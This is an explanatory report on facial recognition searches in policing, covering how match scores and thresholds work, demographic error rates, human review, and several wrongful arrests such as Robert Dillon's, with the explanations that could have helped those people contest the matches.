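# What explanations people affected by biometric AI decisions can use to contest them

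## How does a biometric system reach a result about a person?

A biometric system recognises people, or judges something about them, from measurements of their bodies or behaviour. Police forces compare a face from a surveillance recording with millions of stored photographs, phones unlock when they detect their owner's face, and some universities run software that watches students for signs of cheating in online exams. All of these systems make mistakes, which can lead police to arrest the wrong person or a university to fail an honest student. An affected person is anyone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the help of such a system. To contest a result, they have to persuade somebody that it is wrong, which is hard without knowing how the system reached it.

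### Verification, identification and behavioural biometrics

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the definitions in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, separates two tasks that people often both call facial recognition. Verification is a one-to-one check that a person is who they claim to be, as when an airport gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. Identification is a one-to-many search for an unknown person, as when police compare a face from a street camera with a database. A traveller whom the gate wrongly rejects knows about the check and can try again or go to an officer. A person whom a police search wrongly picks out was never in front of the camera and may learn of the search only when police contact them.

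Behavioural biometrics use the way people act, such as how they walk, speak or type. A bank might verify a customer by comparing the typing rhythm in the current session with the rhythm in the customer's earlier sessions. Other systems, like the examination software above, judge the behaviour itself without checking who the person is.

Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a police force running a search.

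### One picture, from camera to arrest

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a Florida federal court on behalf of a man whom police arrested in 2024, describes how one picture went through such a search. It gives only the plaintiff's side, and it makes several of its claims about the search on "information and belief", meaning that he believes them but cannot yet prove them.

In November 2023 a surveillance camera in a restaurant recorded a man whom police suspected of trying to lure a child away. An officer used a mobile phone to photograph the screen showing the recording. The face in the photograph was turned to one side and partly in shadow. The ACLU alleges that this photograph became the probe image, the picture of an unknown person used in a search. The lead investigator sent the pictures to neighbouring agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office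 ran them through a facial recognition program. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) reports that guidelines from an association of American police chiefs ask a human expert to first judge whether a picture is fit for a search. The ACLU alleges that the sergeant skipped this step.

An analyst may also alter or replace the picture before searching. Frascella, Kunkler and colleagues give examples in *Proposed Brief of Amici Curiae*, which two digital rights groups and a defence lawyers' association submitted to New Jersey's Supreme Court. According to the brief, New York police have pasted another person's eyes into a face, merged photographs of two people, and filled in a chin and left cheek that the camera had missed. When the suspect's own picture produced nothing useful, one analyst searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson because the suspect seemed to look like him.

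*Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the US National Academies, describes how the software works. A detector finds the face, crops it and resizes it, often to only 112 by 112 pixels. That is usually too coarse to show the scars and moles that a human examiner can use to rule somebody out. A neural network then turns the small image into a list of numbers called a template. The network is trained to give similar templates to different pictures of one person and dissimilar templates to pictures of different people. The numbers in a template have no plain meaning, unlike the distances used in 1960s face recognition, such as the width of the mouth, which anyone could check with a ruler.

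The third part, the comparator, computes a similarity score, a single number for how alike two templates are. One common method treats each template as an arrow in a space with many dimensions and measures the angle between the two arrows. The score is not the probability that the pictures show the same person. Each provider has its own scale, which runs from 0 to 1 in one product and from 0 to 19,000 in another.

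In a search, the software typically compares the probe's template with every template in a reference database, which holds faces whose names the deployer already has, and sorts the results. The search can return only people in that database. UK police run roughly 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million pictures of people they have detained, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it commissioned. A Florida system that the Jacksonville sheriff's office can use held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving licence photographs, so a search there can return someone who has never had any contact with the police.

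The owner of a face recognition system can set a threshold, a similarity score that a stored face must reach before the system reports it as a match. According to the National Academies, police in criminal investigations more often use no threshold and have the system return a candidate list, a fixed number of the most similar faces. Such a search returns names even when the person in the picture is not in the database, in which case every name is wrong. US Department of Justice guidance asks police to set a minimum similarity for candidates and to think carefully before showing scores to the people who review the candidates.

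A reviewer then chooses from the list of candidates. The National Academies warn that this person may be untrained and under time pressure. In Florida, the sergeant emailed the investigator that the pictures had "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to one man. According to the ACLU, the sergeant did not mention in the email how many candidates the search had returned, what scores the others had, or how poor the picture was, and nothing indicates that the investigator asked.

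The investigator ordered a lineup of six photographs that included the matched man's, and the restaurant's manager picked him out. Some months later the investigator applied for an arrest warrant, quoting the 93% figure, and a judge signed it. In UK practice, before anyone acts on a search, a trained operator compares the returned pictures by eye and passes a likely match to an investigating officer, who must also look for other evidence.

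Each of these steps could leave something behind for a person to check later, though no general rule makes police keep all of it.

| Step | Who acts | Record that could exist |
|---|---|---|
| Filming | Shop, resident or police | Original video file with time and place |
| Choosing the probe image | Investigator | The chosen frame and a note on its quality |
| Editing | Analyst | The picture before and after, with the changes |
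| Choosing database and software | Deployer | Database name and size; algorithm and version |
| Comparing templates | Provider's software | Search log with every returned score |
| Setting a threshold or list length | System owner, sometimes the analyst | The setting in force on that day |
| Picking a candidate | Analyst | The full list, and reasons for rejecting the others |
| Confirming | Witness or second officer | The lineup photographs and the witness's own words |
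| Deciding | Officer, prosecutor, judge | The warrant application and the case file behind it |

### Why the threshold trades one error for another

The system computes a similarity score for two pictures and reports a match if the score is at or above a threshold. A false match is a reported match between pictures of two different people, and the false match rate is the share of all different-person comparisons that produce one. A false non-match occurs when two pictures of the same person score below the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of all same-person comparisons in which this happens. Raising the threshold can remove both correct and false matches but cannot add any, so the false match rate falls or stays the same, while the false non-match rate rises or stays the same.

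The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the test behind the Home Office's summary, measures this for whole searches. The laboratory ran the Cognitec algorithm that UK police use against about 180,000 photographs, searching 3,513 times for people who were in that database and 3,914 times for people who were not. At a threshold of 0.90, the system found the right person in 91.9% of the first group of searches and never returned a stranger in the second. At 0.80, it found the right person in 99.0% of the first group and returned at least one stranger in 2.7% of the second. At 0.70, the figures were 99.8% and 32.6%. The test pictures were in focus and the volunteers cooperated, so the system would probably do worse with a blurred still from a street camera.

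The choice of threshold is partly a choice about who bears the errors, since a missed match loses the police a lead and a false one harms a stranger. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold after learning in September 2024 that the system wrongly suggested women, Black people and people aged 40 and under more often than others. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the next month the council reversed the decision. Neither the council nor the Home Office would tell the reporters which threshold police now use, so a person picked out by such a search cannot look it up.

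A better algorithm reduces the trade-off between missing the right person and returning strangers. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, in tests, an algorithm from another company, Idemia, found every person it should have found and returned no strangers at any threshold from 3052 to 3981. Cognitec's thresholds are below 1, so a score means little without the name of the software that produced it.

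### Four questions an explanation can answer

Somebody who asks for an explanation of the Florida result could be asking any of these:

- How does the model work? The answer covers its training, its scale of scores and its error rates in tests. It is the same for everyone whom the system searches. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, file it under the justification for using a model at all, a matter that experts have to establish and that laypeople can reasonably expect them to have established.
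- Why did the model give this output? The answer concerns one probe image and one candidate. Much technical work here produces saliency maps, heat maps of the image regions that most affected the output, which according to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) fall short of an account that users or forensic analysts could follow.
- How did people use the output? Here the answer is the sergeant's email, the investigator's reading of it and the wording of the warrant application.
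- What else supports the decision? The answer is corroboration, evidence for the identification that does not itself derive from the match. The ACLU argues that the lineup fails this test, because the search had already selected the man for his resemblance to the suspect, and the manager then chose the face that most resembled the suspect.

Research on explainable AI has focused on the model. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026), for example, assumes that users in forensic work want either the true reason for a system's decision or a general understanding of what the system will do. Neither explanation would reveal the sergeant's email. Huang and Grote acknowledge this gap and limit their analysis to fully automated decisions, because a human decision-maker adds more to explain. An officer can misuse a good prediction or compensate for a bad one.

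### Contestation and recourse

Contestation means challenging a decision as wrong so that somebody reviews and reverses it, while recourse means accepting the decision as valid and changing one's situation to get a different one next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) illustrates the difference with a refused loan. An applicant who seeks recourse agrees that she would not have repaid, and asks what to change so that she gets the loan and repays it. An applicant who contests the refusal maintains that she would have repaid without changing anything, and wants evidence of that.

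Most explanation methods for affected people were designed to provide recourse, meaning advice on what a person could change to get a different result. This is little help in a police search, because advice on how to look less like the suspect doesn't help a man who was 300 miles from the crime. Recourse is more useful in verification, where a traveller rejected by a gate can take off their glasses and try again, although the mistake is still the system's.

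Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative, since the person takes the decision and the advice at face value, and contestation as adversarial, since the organisation holding the information may lose trust or face a lawsuit if the person finds an error. They also distinguish information that shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review, from information that is enough to overturn the decision outright. Their definition of contestability requires only enough to trigger a review. This lower standard helps only if somebody is obliged to carry out the review, and *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) counts channels for a challenge and a process for reviewing it as parts of contestability, alongside the explanation.

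### Who wants an explanation, and for what

The affected person wants the result reversed and usually depends on a lawyer for that. The lawyer needs different information than the client does, as *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) points out, and may be unable to audit a system or interpret raw audit data. The provider wants to find and fix faults, and heat maps are best suited to this task. It also has trade secrets to protect, often including how it compares templates. The deployer needs to know how far its staff can rely on a match, and later has to defend what they did with it.

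Courts become involved at different stages. A judge considering a warrant application has to decide whether the evidence justifies an arrest, generally after hearing only from the police. A trial judge may have to decide whether the defence gets to see the candidate list as part of discovery, the evidence and information that one side must give the other.

Regulators look across thousands of searches for patterns that no single affected person could see. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators and auditors may demand rigorous, formal documentation, which can conflict with end users' wish for simplicity. Regulators also depend on deployers for information. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy head of the UK's data protection regulator said the office had learned of the bias in the police algorithm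 only the week before. Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year.

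## What cleared the people who were wrongly arrested?

The Florida search picked out Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber in Fort Myers. Prosecutors dropped the charge against him in October 2024, and he is now suing the police with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). His complaint consists of allegations, but it gives dates for most of the evidence that police had before they arrested him.

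### What police knew about Robert Dillon

The suspect approached the girl at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach on 2 November 2023. According to the ACLU, the restaurant's manager told the investigator that the suspect was a regular customer whom she had seen several times. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The investigator phoned Dillon on 15 December, the day the sergeant emailed the investigator about the "93% match". Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, except to pass the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The investigator replied, "I'm convinced it's you."

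In January the investigator asked for a search of licence plate readers, cameras that log the plates of passing cars. No reader in the county had recorded either of Dillon's two vehicles on the day of the incident or the days before and after it. Dillon could have come in another car, so this doesn't prove that he was absent, but it counts against the match. The investigator had the result two days after the manager picked Dillon from the lineup.

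The investigator had other ways to check. The man on the video collected his food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered online or by phone, but the ACLU believes police never asked McDonald's for the account or payment details. It also believes the investigator never looked through older footage for the regular customer's earlier visits, which might have given him a clearer image. Nobody showed the girl any photographs. The case record has no entries between 19 January and 31 July 2024, when the investigator applied for a warrant.

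The judge who signed the warrant the next day read about the 93% match and the manager's choice. The ACLU alleges that the investigator left out:

- the plate search and its result;
- the manager's remark that the man was a regular, and the distance to Dillon's home;
- the phone call, including Dillon's denial and the scar;
- the poor quality of the picture that the sergeant had searched with;
- the department's own rule that search results are only leads;
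- the fact that the manager had been busy and had not seen everything that passed between the man and the girl;
- the fact that she saw the six photographs side by side as well as one at a time. The investigator called the lineup "sequential", a method meant to make a witness compare each face with her memory and not with the other faces.

A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024. Dillon spent the night in jail, borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out, and could not work for about a month. Prosecutors dropped the charge 59 days after the arrest. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* reports that their reasons were similar to those in another Jacksonville case, where the suspect could show he had been in a different state.

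Eight months before the arrest, Dillon told the investigator the decisive facts without knowing anything about the software. It was the judge who needed an explanation before signing the warrant, one that covered the evidence against the match as well as the match itself, and she didn't have it.

### Why a lineup can repeat the software's mistake

The manager's choice looked like a second piece of evidence. It was probably the first one again, for reasons that don't depend on any carelessness on her part:

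1. Since a search can return names even when the culprit is not in the database, the best candidate may be an innocent lookalike, and a database of tens of millions of pictures is likely to contain a good one.
2. Police place the candidate's photograph among "fillers", photographs of people they know to be innocent. They choose fillers who resemble the candidate. They cannot choose them for resembling the culprit, whom they have not found.
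3. The candidate therefore looks like the culprit, while the fillers look like somebody who looks like the culprit.
4. The witness searches for the face closest to the one she remembers, and finds the candidate.

The manager wrote that she was "100% percent sure", and she may well have been.

A witness's choice from a lineup is weaker evidence of guilt if police found the suspect through a face search, as in this invented example. Suppose that a witness who sees the real culprit in a lineup picks him eight times in ten. If police found an innocent suspect by a means unrelated to his face, such as a car registration, she might pick him one time in ten, so her choice would multiply the odds that the suspect is guilty by eight. If police found him because a search rated his face as similar to the culprit's, she might pick him six times in ten, and her choice would multiply the odds by only about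 1.3.

A second witness adds little when the suspect was chosen for his looks, since both witnesses are judging the same resemblance. In Action News Jax's *JSO*, the Jacksonville sheriff's office defends its arrest of Jalil Richardson, a man from Charlotte, North Carolina, over the sale of a stolen car. It says that the buyer and his brother, who had both spent about half an hour with the seller, each picked Richardson from a lineup, and that the buyer identified him again at a court hearing. The hearing identification was not independent either, because the buyer had already picked Richardson's photograph.

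An officer who compares two pictures by eye has the same difficulty. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU describe cases in which this comparison was the only confirmation police had. By their count, contaminated lineups led to at least seven wrongful arrests. In the ACLU's complaint, which is a few months newer and includes Richardson, such lineups account for more than half of 15 known US cases.

Under its settlement with Robert Williams, whom its officers wrongly arrested in 2020, Detroit's police department no longer allows officers to request a warrant based only on a facial recognition result and a lineup. Indiana has a similar law. Telling the judge about the search is a weaker safeguard. Dillon's investigator did so, and added that the manager had chosen the "same subject" whom the sergeant had identified with facial recognition. A judge could easily take that for two sources in agreement,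 unless she knew that the search had determined who appeared in the lineup.

### Where the evidence against the match came from

Randal Reid of Georgia had never been to Louisiana when police near Atlanta stopped him in November 2022 on a Louisiana warrant for the theft of designer handbags. The detective who obtained the warrant had identified him with Clearview AI, a program that searches billions of pictures collected from the internet. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that the detective's affidavit attributed the identification to "a credible source". A detective in Baton Rouge then relied on that identification for a second warrant. Reid's lawyer pointed out to the sheriff's office that Reid and the man on the video differed physically, and the office withdrew both warrants. Phone records later showed that Reid had been in Georgia.

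The affidavit against Reid cited "a credible source", which would lead a lawyer to look for an informant with a grudge or a poor memory, but there was no informant. An accurate phrase in its place would have shown the defence what kind of mistake to look for. The sheriff's office later paid Reid $200,000 without admitting fault.

In Kimberlee Williams's case, the origin of the match became less clear each time someone passed it on. Someone had withdrawn thousands of dollars from other people's accounts at Maryland banks in December 2019 and January 2020. According to Yu and Wessler, a bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told one county's police that the identification came from facial recognition, but not who had run the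 search or how. The investigator wrote to police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county. Those two forces could believe that the first had its own evidence, although all three were relying on the same search by an unknown person on the list.

Williams lived in Oklahoma and had spent that Christmas there with her family, and she had social media posts tagged with the location. Security staff at a military base detained her in June 2021, about a year and a half after the withdrawals. People need to know which day is in question to prove where they were, and their whereabouts become harder to prove the longer police wait.

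In Angela Lipps's case, it mattered which picture police had searched. A woman had used a fake military ID to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on the ID through Clearview AI, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2, and it returned Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. Fargo's then police chief, Dave Zibolski, said at a press conference that his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). He pointed out that the face on a fake ID need not belong to the person carrying it.

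The software may have been right that the photograph resembled Lipps. The mistake was treating the face on the card as the thief's. Neither a better algorithm nor a perfect account of how it compared the two faces would have exposed that mistake, but the name of the file that West Fargo searched with would have. Zibolski, the police chief, said he learned of the mix-up in March 2026, eight months after the arrest, so until then he could not have given Lipps the correct explanation even if she had asked.

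Bank records that placed Lipps in Tennessee led prosecutors to drop the case on Christmas Eve 2025. Her public defender told KFGO, a Fargo radio station, that he had used them to prove that she should never have been a suspect. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that the Fargo detective had compared the surveillance video with her social media accounts and driving licence photograph. The lawsuit she filed in September lists differences in build, facial features and tattoos between her and the thief, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU told A&E that police also had the thief's fingerprints and DNA. Fargo denies all of her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to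 dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

Jalil Richardson had equally good evidence. His timesheets showed him at work some 400 miles from Jacksonville when the stolen car changed hands in April 2025. WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice* reports that his lawyer tried for months to present them. Two judges found probable cause, the level of suspicion that US law requires for an arrest, and prosecutors filed charges. They dropped the case in May 2026, after Richardson had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. More information about the search might have led the second judge, who heard from both sides, to give the lineups less weight. But Richardson already had the timesheets that cleared him, and he needed an official who would act on them.

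In some cases, the police could have ruled out the person they arrested by comparing his appearance with the suspect's. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering both arms, unlike the suspect. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man they wanted. The software compares only the cropped face, so these differences could not have lowered the match score. For both men, the useful explanation was the full, uncropped image at the first interview.

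| Person | Evidence against the match | Who had it | Time in jail | What would have helped, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | DNA and fingerprints; an alibi | Police, who did not wait for the laboratory; Parks | 10 days | A list of pending tests, before the warrant |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, 2019 | Tattooed arms | Anyone comparing him with the full picture | 3 days | The picture itself, at the first interview |
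| Kimberlee Williams, Maryland warrants, 2021 | Posts tagged in Oklahoma | Williams | 6 months | Who ran the search, before each warrant; the dates of the crimes, on arrest |
| Randal Reid, Louisiana warrants, 2022 | Physical differences; phone records | Sheriff's office; Reid's side | 6 days | The true source of the identification, in the affidavit |
| Robert Dillon, Florida, 2024 | Plate search, distance, scar | The investigator | 1 night | The evidence against the match, before the judge signed |
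| Angela Lipps, North Dakota warrant, 2025 | Bank records | Her lawyer, once he had obtained them | Over 5 months | Which picture police had searched with, before the warrant |
| Jalil Richardson, Florida warrant | Work timesheets | His employer, then his lawyer | Nearly 3 months | A prompt review of the timesheets, on arrest |

The strength of the evidence did not determine how long people stayed in jail. Lipps and Richardson had documents that put them in another state, yet each spent months in jail, and Williams spent even longer. All three were jailed first near home and then near the crime. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) puts Lipps's wait in Tennessee at 108 days. That wait was partly due to alleged probation violations in an older, unrelated matter, and she could not pay the $100,000 bail that a court then set in North Dakota.

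A suspect arrested on a warrant from elsewhere is also far from anyone who can answer questions about the case. When Dillon protested, the deputy at his door told him that the investigation was "all Jacksonville". Officers who carry out another force's warrant typically have little information beyond the warrant itself, so an explanation kept in the investigating force's files cannot reach the suspect on the day of the arrest.

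Unlike the others, Robert Williams learned early that facial recognition had led to his arrest. TechSpot reports that Detroit police told him during questioning that they had arrested him solely because of a facial recognition lineup. Kimberlee Williams found out only later that a search had led to her arrest. Dillon remembers the investigator telling him about a mugshot and surveillance footage, which would have sounded to him like an ordinary comparison by a person who had some reason to pull out his picture. Early disclosure did not free Robert Williams at once, and he spent about thirty hours in detention, but it let him and his lawyers challenge the facial recognition evidence.

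### Leads, successes and a count of fifteen

Police forces commonly respond to these cases by saying that a search produces a lead and that officers must find the evidence themselves. The Jacksonville sheriff's office called facial recognition "one tool among many" in Richardson's case. The sheriff had earlier said that if anyone brought him a facial recognition hit as their probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. The sheriff's office that runs Florida's shared database went further, saying the officer in Dillon's case was wrong to find probable cause based on a search. Jacksonville Beach's police replied that the decision on the warrant was up to prosecutors.

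The ACLU agrees with the first part. Wessler told A&E that a search result is about as reliable as an anonymous tip, which police would check in many ways before acting on. The dispute is over what counts as checking. Jacksonville Beach already had a written rule that results are "strictly investigative leads" and that officers must make their own determination of identity. The rule did not specify which evidence is independent of a search, so an officer could treat a lineup as the required determination. In the Richardson case, the sheriff's office still cites the lineups as proof that it did more than follow the software.

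Police also point out that facial recognition searches solve crimes, and some do. In 2025 a hit helped to recapture one of ten men who had escaped from a New Orleans jail, according to Biometric Update. But neither a success like this nor a list of wrongful arrests shows how often searches find the wrong person.

The ACLU's count of 15 is a minimum. Yu and Wessler listed 14 people in April 2026, and Richardson's case became public in June. Both that list and the complaint's review of cases omit at least two people. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) covers the 2024 arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes the arrest of a man it calls "Nick", which also involved the Jacksonville sheriff's office. Cases also surface slowly. Kimberlee Williams's arrest took almost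 five years to become public, and Christopher Gatlin's in St. Louis took more than three.

Some errors will never be discovered. Defendants cannot report a search they do not know about, and Reid's affidavit and Williams's warrant applications concealed the search. The people on the list also had evidence against the match, such as a payslip, a bank card or a visible tattoo. A person who was home alone at the time may have no such evidence, and may plead guilty or lose at trial. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville detectives arrested over a $50 drug deal in 2015, is not on the list. He has always maintained that the search in his case produced a false match, but he could not get enough information about it to test the claim.

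The error rate depends on whether the 15 errors are divided by the number of searches or the number of arrests. If US police searched as often as UK police do, they would have run roughly two million searches in seven years, and 15 errors would be fewer than one in 100,000. But most searches lead to no arrest, so the error rate among arrests based on a search and a lineup could be far higher. Nobody can calculate that rate without knowing how many such arrests police make.

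Yu and Wessler note that most of the people in the count are Black, but the count also doesn't show why. Higher false match rates for Black people could produce that pattern, and so could police searching for Black suspects more often, or a database that holds more of their photographs. Separating these causes would take records of every search, including those that didn't lead to an arrest.

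## What do a match score and a human check tell the person matched?

A match score reflects only two templates. The chance that both pictures show the same person also depends on how many faces the software compared and whether the culprit's face was among them. An investigator who hears of a "93% match", as Robert Dillon's did, may mistake the score for a 93% chance that the software is right. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit to it. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) states that similarity scores "cannot be understood as probabilities".

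Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by a NIST computer scientist, gives the scores that four algorithms produced for two pictures of John Lennon, about five years apart:

| Algorithm | Score | How often two different people score this high | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | Less than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | Less than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
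| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 1 in 500 | Failed match |
| Cogent, 2014 | 2521 | 48 in 100 | Failed match |

The scores are on different scales, so they cannot be compared. The third column gives the false match rate each system would have if its owner set the threshold at that score. This rate means much the same thing for every product, so Dillon's investigator would have learned far more from it than from "93%". But it is not the probability that the match is wrong either.

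### How many strangers does a large search return?

A false match rate describes one comparison, and a search makes millions of them. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* models a search as many one-to-one comparisons. The following illustrative example uses the reported size of Florida's FACES database, 38.5 million images, and three invented figures: a false match rate of 1 in 10 million, a 50% chance that the culprit is in the database, and a 90% chance that the software finds him if he is.

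- Expected strangers per search: 38.5 million ÷ 10 million = 3.85, or about 3.9.
- Expected appearances of the culprit per search: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
- Share of candidates who are the culprit: 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 3.85) = 0.105, or about one in ten.

A hundred such searches would return the culprit 45 times and a stranger 385 times. The answer moves a great deal with some of the assumptions and little with others:

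| Change to the example | Expected strangers | Candidates who are the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 10% |
| False match rate of 1 in 1 million | 38.5 | 1% |
| False match rate of 1 in 100 million | 0.4 | 54% |
| Culprit certainly in the database | 3.9 | 19% |
| Culprit in the database with probability 0.1 | 3.9 | 2% |
| Software finds him only half the time | 3.9 | 6% |
| Database of 1 million images | 0.1 | 82% |

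The invented false match rate is plausible. The National Physical Laboratory's result for the UK police algorithm at a threshold of 0.80 implies roughly one false match in 7 million comparisons. If that rate held for the 19 million pictures that UK police search, each search would return about three strangers.

The example counts images as if each showed a different person. Police databases often hold several photographs of one person, and someone who resembles the culprit in one may resemble him in the others. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) mentions a NIST test set with 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people. At that ratio, Florida's images would show about 18 million people. If all of a lookalike's photographs matched whenever one did, the search would return 1.8 strangers on average, and about one candidate in five would be the culprit.

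How a laboratory measures the false match rate also matters. NIST recommends estimating it from pairs of people of similar age, sex and ethnicity, who are harder to tell apart. Such a rate applies only to people in the database who resemble the culprit in those ways, so multiplying it by the size of the whole database overestimates how many strangers would match. Relatives can make the estimate too low. Identical twins, who make up 0.7% of the US population according to Grother, tend to score as if they were one person.

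All of this assumes that the system has a threshold. Without one, a search returns candidates even if the culprit is not in the database, and if it lists ten different people, at least nine are innocent. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in an Ohio case, cites a Detroit police employee's testimony that searches there could return "anywhere up to 10 to 100 or 500" candidates.

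Bhatta and colleagues trained a small neural network to detect when the person searched for is not in the database. It uses the ranks of three other photographs of the top candidate. They reasoned that a stranger often comes first because of an accidental feature of one photograph, such as the lighting, a beard or an expression. His other photographs should rank much lower, whereas the real culprit's should all rank near the top. With clear probe images of Black men, the network judged correctly in 97.7% of searches whether the person was in the database, against 71.4% for a threshold on the score. The test databases held thousands of people, not millions, and the method does not work for someone with only one photograph on file. But police could look up the ranks of a suspect's other photographs for any past search that they can repeat.

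### What the best algorithms achieve, and on which pictures

According to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1N*, NIST ranks algorithms by how often they miss a person who is in the database, with thresholds set so that 3 in every 1,000 searches for people who are not in it return a false match. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, from April 2025, reports that the Japanese company NEC had the best result on 12 million mugshots, an error rate of 0.07%. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results for its own algorithm in the latest round.

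NEC's figures give a very different result. If the culprit is again in the database half the time, a thousand searches would return him about 500 times and a stranger about three times, so more than 99% of the candidates would be the right person. The threshold is strict enough to allow only about one false match in 4 billion comparisons.

The chance that a match is correct may therefore be closer to 10% or to 99%, depending on the software, the threshold and the pictures. Grother said in June 2026 that a face search will succeed every time if it uses a recent leading algorithm, the database contains a picture of the person, the pictures were taken not too many years apart, they haven't been manipulated, and problems with their quality are limited. He names continued use of old algorithms as a risk. A police force that bought its software years ago can't assume that NEC's 2025 error rate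 applies to it.

NIST's best results come from comparing mugshots with mugshots. According to *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024), one apparent factor in the known wrongful arrests is the mistaken belief that surveillance camera pictures give the same accuracy. Bad pictures can make the software miss people, but Grother shows that they can also create false matches, which can harm innocent people. Two different people can get a high score when one picture measures only 32 by 24 pixels, and the false match rate at a given threshold rises as the head turns away from the camera. The face in Dillon's probe image was turned to one side.

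A poor picture does not always make a match worthless. Grother put his own 2004 portrait among pictures of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They ranked it first, with high scores, even when he searched with a 2014 picture in full profile. A person who argues only that the picture was bad may face such evidence in reply. The better argument is that nobody has measured how often this software, at this threshold, confuses strangers in pictures like this one. According to the brief by Frascella and colleagues, no US police search has to meet a minimum quality for the probe.

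### Higher error rates for some groups

A system usually applies one threshold to everybody, but strangers from some groups score higher against each other than strangers from other groups. In NIST's example, one algorithm returned a stranger about 200 times as often in searches for East Asian women as in searches for eastern European women, and 19 times as often in searches for West African women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of eastern European women.

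These ratios partly reflect who was in the database. It held about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 eastern European women and 11,000 West African women, and NIST warns that more entries mean more chances of a false match. If strangers match mainly within their own group, dividing by group size gives a false match rate per comparison about 60 times higher for East Asian women and 50 times higher for West African women than for eastern European women. The apparent tenfold gap between East Asian and West African women then nearly disappears.

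Grother gives rates per comparison for another algorithm, using good photographs of men aged 20 to 35. Photographs of two different eastern European men matched falsely about once in 24,000 comparisons, and those of two different West African men about once in 1,550. A fifteenfold difference like this would raise the 3.9 strangers in the Florida example to nearly 60, and fewer than one candidate in a hundred would be the culprit. An accurate average error rate can therefore mislead the person it is quoted against, who needs the rate for people like them.

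### What a human reviewer adds

A police force will usually reply that a trained person checked the result. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) summarises several experiments on such checks. In one, professional facial examiners looked at the eight most similar faces from more than a million passport pictures and found the right person about 70% of the time. The ACLU's Ohio brief puts the average error of human operators at 50%, citing evidence that some of the same researchers gave to the UK Parliament. The 50% figure covers operators in general, so training probably accounts for some of the difference.

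Better software can make the reviewer's work harder. In another of the experiments, examiners who used a newer, more accurate algorithm picked the right person less often when he was on the list, and rejected the whole list less often when he wasn't. The algorithm had filled the list with closer lookalikes. In an experiment with Australian government examiners and lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces, longer lists also led to more false alarms and fewer correct choices. The Michigan examiner who picked out Robert Williams chose the ninth of 243 candidates.

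The ACLU argues that a high score also sways the reviewer, who may trust the software's ranking over their own eyes or assume that the culprit must be on the list. It relies on a 2010 paper about automation in general, which makes the effect likely but doesn't measure its size for faces. Researchers, or a police force testing its own staff, could measure the effect by showing reviewers the same pairs of faces with different scores. Hiding the scores until the reviewer has decided avoids the problem. EU law requires a second reviewer for some systems, but this helps less if both reviewers have seen the same score.

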